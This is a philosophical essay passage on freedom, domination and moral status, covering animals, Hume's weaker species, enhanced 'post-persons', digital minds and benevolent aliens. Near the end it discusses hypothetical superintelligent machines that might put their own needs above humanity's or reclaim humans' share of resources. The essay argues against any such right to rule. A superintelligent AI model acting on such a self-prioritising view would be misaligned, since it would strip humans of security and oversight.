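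Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object to Pettit's account of freedom, arguing that power restricts freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. If a master were certain never to interfere, the slave would seem to have lost no freedom. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't support a higher being's right to rule, because on their view the being's power is harmless only if the being never uses it to rule.

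### Interests without plans

The slave in Pettit's example has plans of her own that her master could ruin. A pig has interests but probably no plans for her life, so it is less clear that dominating her can wrong her.

Cochrane thinks that for most animals, liberty matters only as a means to other things, such as avoiding suffering, while for most humans it also matters in itself. His example is *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme and that his wife and friends are actors. Truman's life is pleasant, but most of us think it isn't a good one for him. Similarly, a woman whose master had brought her up to want only to serve him would still be better off free. Cochrane thinks this is because both can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life, but somebody else has decided for them what that life will be.

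A horse can't reflect on its goals. So breeding and training a child to be a gymnast, without giving her a say, would harm her even if she enjoyed it, whereas training a horse for show-jumping harms the horse only if it suffers or misses out on something else it needs. A well-loved dog can also satisfy his desires for food, exercise and company without being free. Cochrane concludes that we should regulate how people use most animals much more strictly than any country does now, but needn't abolish every use. He thinks states should ban keeping and using great apes, whales and dolphins as a precaution, because they may be able to reflect on their goals.

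Cochrane considers the objection that his argument would also allow people to keep and use babies and severely disabled adults. He answers that it rules out anything that harms them, including slavery and painful experiments, and that we already let babies appear in plays. This is mostly convincing, but a baby's parents have to answer to doctors, teachers and courts, while a horse's owner has to answer to hardly anyone. His argument may show that keeping a horse needn't harm it, but not that the owner should have unchecked power.

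*Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* gives one of two replies to Cochrane. It rejects his emphasis on control over one's life and suggests that any being capable of agency has an interest in not being interfered with or dominated. This resembles the weaker of Feldman's two standards, on which any kind of will is enough.

Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, is willing to assume that freedom is only a means for animals, but he denies that we could simply give them whatever it is a means to. He borrows an example from Carter about two people who both want to teach. One can choose from ten careers, while the other can either teach or do nothing. The first is better placed, even though both will become teachers, because people's tastes change and nobody knows in advance what they will want. Schmidt thinks similar reasoning applies to animals. A pig might come to prefer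 a shadier spot or a different companion, and her keeper might never guess. If she has more space and choice, her welfare depends less on how well he understands her.

This argument supports a bigger field well, but it does not yet count against the farmer's power over the pig. Schmidt himself doubts that Pettit's idea applies to animals, since it is unclear why they should care about unused power.

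But something can be bad for a pig even if she doesn't care about it, just as a vitamin deficiency can be bad for a woman who hasn't noticed it. The pig's kind farmer may die, go bankrupt or change his mind, and the next owner may be cruel. Unchecked power therefore endangers the pig, even if only a being with plans can resent it as an insult. That difference makes it worse, in one respect, to dominate the woman, but it doesn't make it acceptable to dominate the pig.

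It may be impossible to avoid dominating animals altogether. In *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination*, Allen and von Essen discuss Marcel Wissenburg's argument that our relations with animals will always resemble feudalism. To escape domination, the governed must be able to challenge the rules, which a pig can't do. Allen and von Essen reply that this obstacle can be overcome if we understand well enough how animals are vulnerable to domination. Other people can challenge rules for babies, who can't do it themselves. Similarly, an inspector who could enter the farm without warning and a court that would hear a case on a pig's behalf would at least make the farmer accountable.

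The inspector and the judge would still be human. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Williams observes that oppressed people eventually speak for themselves, whereas humans will always have to act as trustees for other animals. The comparison is useful because a trustee has great power over someone else's property but may not use that power for his own benefit.

### Creatures too weak to resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a species living among us that could reason but was so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but we wouldn't owe them justice, and they couldn't own anything we wanted to take.

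This follows from his theory that justice is a set of rules people adopt because the rules are useful. People leave one another's property alone because they all gain from it. The stronger species would gain nothing by making such a bargain with creatures it could already command.

Suppose the creatures discovered how to make explosives. Their minds and their capacity to suffer would be much the same as the day before, but we would now have a reason to bargain with them, and on Hume's theory they would soon have rights. So they had no rights before because they lacked power, not because they were worth less. The rules would have been useful to the creatures from the start, but Hume's theory counts only what is useful to those strong enough to refuse.

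Hume could reply that he was explaining where justice comes from, not calling weak creatures worthless, and he did think we should treat them well. He also wrote that what he called Europeans' great superiority over the Indians had tempted them to imagine themselves in the position of the stronger species and to abandon both justice and humanity. But Pettit's kind master also gives those under him gentle treatment that they have no right to demand, and Hume himself calls the stronger species "arbitrary lords".

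Some philosophers might accept Hume's account of justice and say that Pettit asks for more than the weak can ever have. If they were correct, one kind of objection to rule by the strong would be unavailable, but that wouldn't give the strong a right to rule.

### If something ranked above us

If being superior entitles humans to subordinate pigs, it should also entitle a being superior to humans to subordinate us. Someone who accepts this principle when she is the superior being should be willing to accept it when she is the inferior one.

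Williams reports that Robert Nozick made a similar argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If our greater intelligence gives us a right to eat animals, then visitors from space as far above us as we are above animals would have a right to eat us. Williams isn't sure how good this argument is, because a meat-eater might care about how intelligent animals are, not how far they fall below us. On that view, pigs are too simple to have a right to life but humans aren't, however intelligent the visitors are.

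This reply works, but it gives up Warren's fourth step, which permits *anyone* superior to subordinate *anyone* inferior. The meat-eater is now saying that beings below a certain level have no protection from anyone, superior or not. A dog could then be as entitled as a human to use a pig, if dogs could have rights over anything.

Nozick also considered a view he summed up as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, we may sacrifice an animal whenever the benefits to others are greater than the animal's loss, but we may not sacrifice one person for others. Nozick saw that once there are two levels of beings, we have to ask whether there could be a third, whose members could sacrifice persons for their own benefit.

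Someone could consistently accept all this and agree that the visitors may eat her, but few people who believe in human superiority would. Williams thinks that if the visitors did propose to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights, and we should just defend ourselves. That is sensible advice, but the pig would also defend herself if she could, and the advice doesn't settle whether the visitors would be doing wrong.

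### A status above persons

Philosophers have recently discussed Nozick's third level as a possible result of technology, since drugs, gene editing or computer implants might one day produce people whose minds are far better than ours. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the American philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that even these people wouldn't have a higher moral status. He treated being a person as a range property, which everyone above the threshold has equally. On this view, someone who reasons ten times better than we do is no more a person than we are, just as a very clever citizen is no more a citizen than anyone else.

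If Buchanan is right, humans can rank above pigs without anything ranking above humans. But in the same year, McMahan took the possibility of a higher status seriously. Buchanan's view is also open to the suspicion Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong raised about thresholds that happen to leave humans in the highest rank.

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar went further in 2013 and argued that such beings, which he called post-persons, are possible. We can't say what their status would be like, but he didn't think this counted against the idea, because a mouse can't understand what it is to be a person. He reasoned by induction that since some things have no moral status, sentient beings have some, and persons have more, there is probably another level above persons. This seems weak to me, because the series is very short and a unitarian would say that it ends with sentient beings.

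It is also unclear what a higher status would permit. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* describes a runaway trolley that will kill a human unless someone diverts it towards five sheep. Most people would divert it. If they are right, post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than ours, might be entitled to sacrifice many of us to save one of themselves. Post-persons might also think they may eat us and experiment on us, since many people think we may do this to animals.

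Philosophers have drawn different conclusions:

- Thomas Douglas argued in 2013 that Buchanan's reply fails and that post-persons might make it permissible to harm us in ways that are now wrong. But he thought this needn't make the overall distribution of protection worse, because the new beings would have more of it.
- Ingmar Persson thought it would be good to create them, other things being equal. If they sacrificed us only when morality allowed it, he argued, we would have no moral objection.
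- Agar thought we should avoid creating them. He gives priority to whoever is worst off, and in a world with post-persons that would probably be us.

If people are wrong to eat sheep, then post-persons can't justify eating us by pointing out that we eat sheep. And even if we are right to divert the trolley, we are deciding whom to save in an emergency. That doesn't give the person we save a right to decide where the sheep live, or to breed them so that there will always be some to sacrifice.

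The same chapter also points out that if post-persons ranked higher because they were better at moral reasoning, they would be more likely than us to treat others properly. Schmidtz suggests that seeing ourselves as superior and trying to dominate others is part of our animal nature, and that our ability to see others as equals may be one of the things that make us superior. If so, a being that dominated us because it ranked higher would be failing to do one of the things that supposedly made it superior.

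### Minds with stronger claims

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways in which minds that run on computers might have stronger claims than ours. A "super-beneficiary" would get far more well-being than a human from the same resources, perhaps because it thought faster, cost less to run or could feel more intense pleasure. A "super-patient" would have a higher moral status, so its interests would count for more than ours even when they were equally strong.

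A super-beneficiary would be a problem even for people who reject every ranking of beings. If we gave equal interests equal weight and tried to produce as much well-being as possible, we might have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that a compromise could satisfy almost everybody. If digital minds made the world enormously rich, they could have 99.99 per cent of its resources and humans could still live very well on the other 0.01 per cent. Total well-being would be almost as high as if humans had nothing.

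But a share of the resources wouldn't by itself make us secure. If the digital minds could take back our 0.01 per cent whenever they liked, we would live comfortably but depend on their goodwill, like Hume's creatures. A stronger claim to electricity wouldn't entitle them to govern everyone else who uses it.

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) asks how a sentient superintelligence, a feeling machine far more intelligent than any human, might regard us. Van Belle lists eight principles that such a machine might follow, with a confidence level for each, but admits that the principles are tentative and have no empirical support.

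One is "recurprocity", a word Van Belle made up from "recursive" and "reciprocity". The machine might treat us well in the hope that its own, even more powerful successor would treat it well. Van Belle is highly confident in this, but it depends on the machine expecting a successor and believing that its own behaviour will influence the successor's. A machine that could prevent any successor from existing would have no such reason to treat us well. The principle is also about prudence, so it would give us no grounds for complaint against a machine that didn't need to be prudent.

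He also has high confidence in a "gradualist" principle, under which the machine would put its needs above ours because we were less sentient, as humans do with animals. He has low confidence that a more conscious being would be more moral, since power can corrupt. The paper suggests that we could improve our chances by behaving better and developing AI more ethically. It also includes a scorecard of how much humans have helped bring superintelligence about.

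Behaving better is good advice anyway. But if the machine protected us only because we had been useful or interesting, it would be valuing us for its own sake rather than ours. Van Belle's principles are also predictions about what a higher being might do, and a being can have motives for ruling us without having a right to.

### Taking our own side

Williams imagined the arrival of benevolent, reasonable aliens who have been much more successful than us at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence causes instability, so they propose to take charge and painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our customs. Some humans want to cooperate, while others resist under the slogan "Defend humanity".

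Williams thinks loyalty to their own species gives the resisters a genuine ethical reason to resist. He says we already rely on this loyalty when we rush to rescue people from a burning building just because they are human. He also thinks it could be terrible if humans had to justify all their attitudes by principles they shared with the aliens. If the aliens concluded that the universe would be better without us, the humans who had cooperated might have to agree. He writes that "Which side are you on?" is the only question left by that point.

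Williams claimed that "it's a human being" is a reason, and Savulescu objected that a white supremacist could ask the same question. The objection is at least as serious here, because almost any group could use loyalty to excuse how it treats outsiders.

The first of Williams's two answers is that racists have seldom relied on race alone. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas we favour humans openly, without such excuses. But a racist who stopped making false claims and appealed only to loyalty would be just as prejudiced, though more honest.

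Williams's second answer is that a white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because the others can ask how they should treat him. With animals, Williams says, how we should treat them is the only question there could be. This is a real difference between animals and people, but it doesn't settle whose interests should count, because babies can't take part in the argument either and their interests still count. Williams accepts that critics of human prejudice often have a point about particular ways we treat animals, and that loyalty to a group often comes with lies and violence.

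He also notices that many people approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups and distrust it in dominant ones, but he doesn't try to explain why. One explanation is that the two use it for different purposes. A colonist who stands by his fellow colonists to keep the local people out of government is claiming authority over them, while a Basque who defends her language against people who want to suppress it claims no authority over those people. The humans who resist the aliens are like the Basque. A farmer who appeals to human loyalty to justify his power over pigs is like the aliens, and loyalty to his own side gives him no more right to rule than the aliens' loyalty gives them.

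The resisters may not need loyalty anyway. They have plans for their own lives, and the aliens propose to take control of those lives without having to answer to them. Any beings who could make plans would have the same complaint, including the aliens if we were stronger. Williams might reply that these aliens know from long experience that leaving us alone leads to injustice. That could justify stopping us from harming one another, as a police force does, provided we could hold the aliens to account, but it wouldn't justify controlling the rest of our lives.
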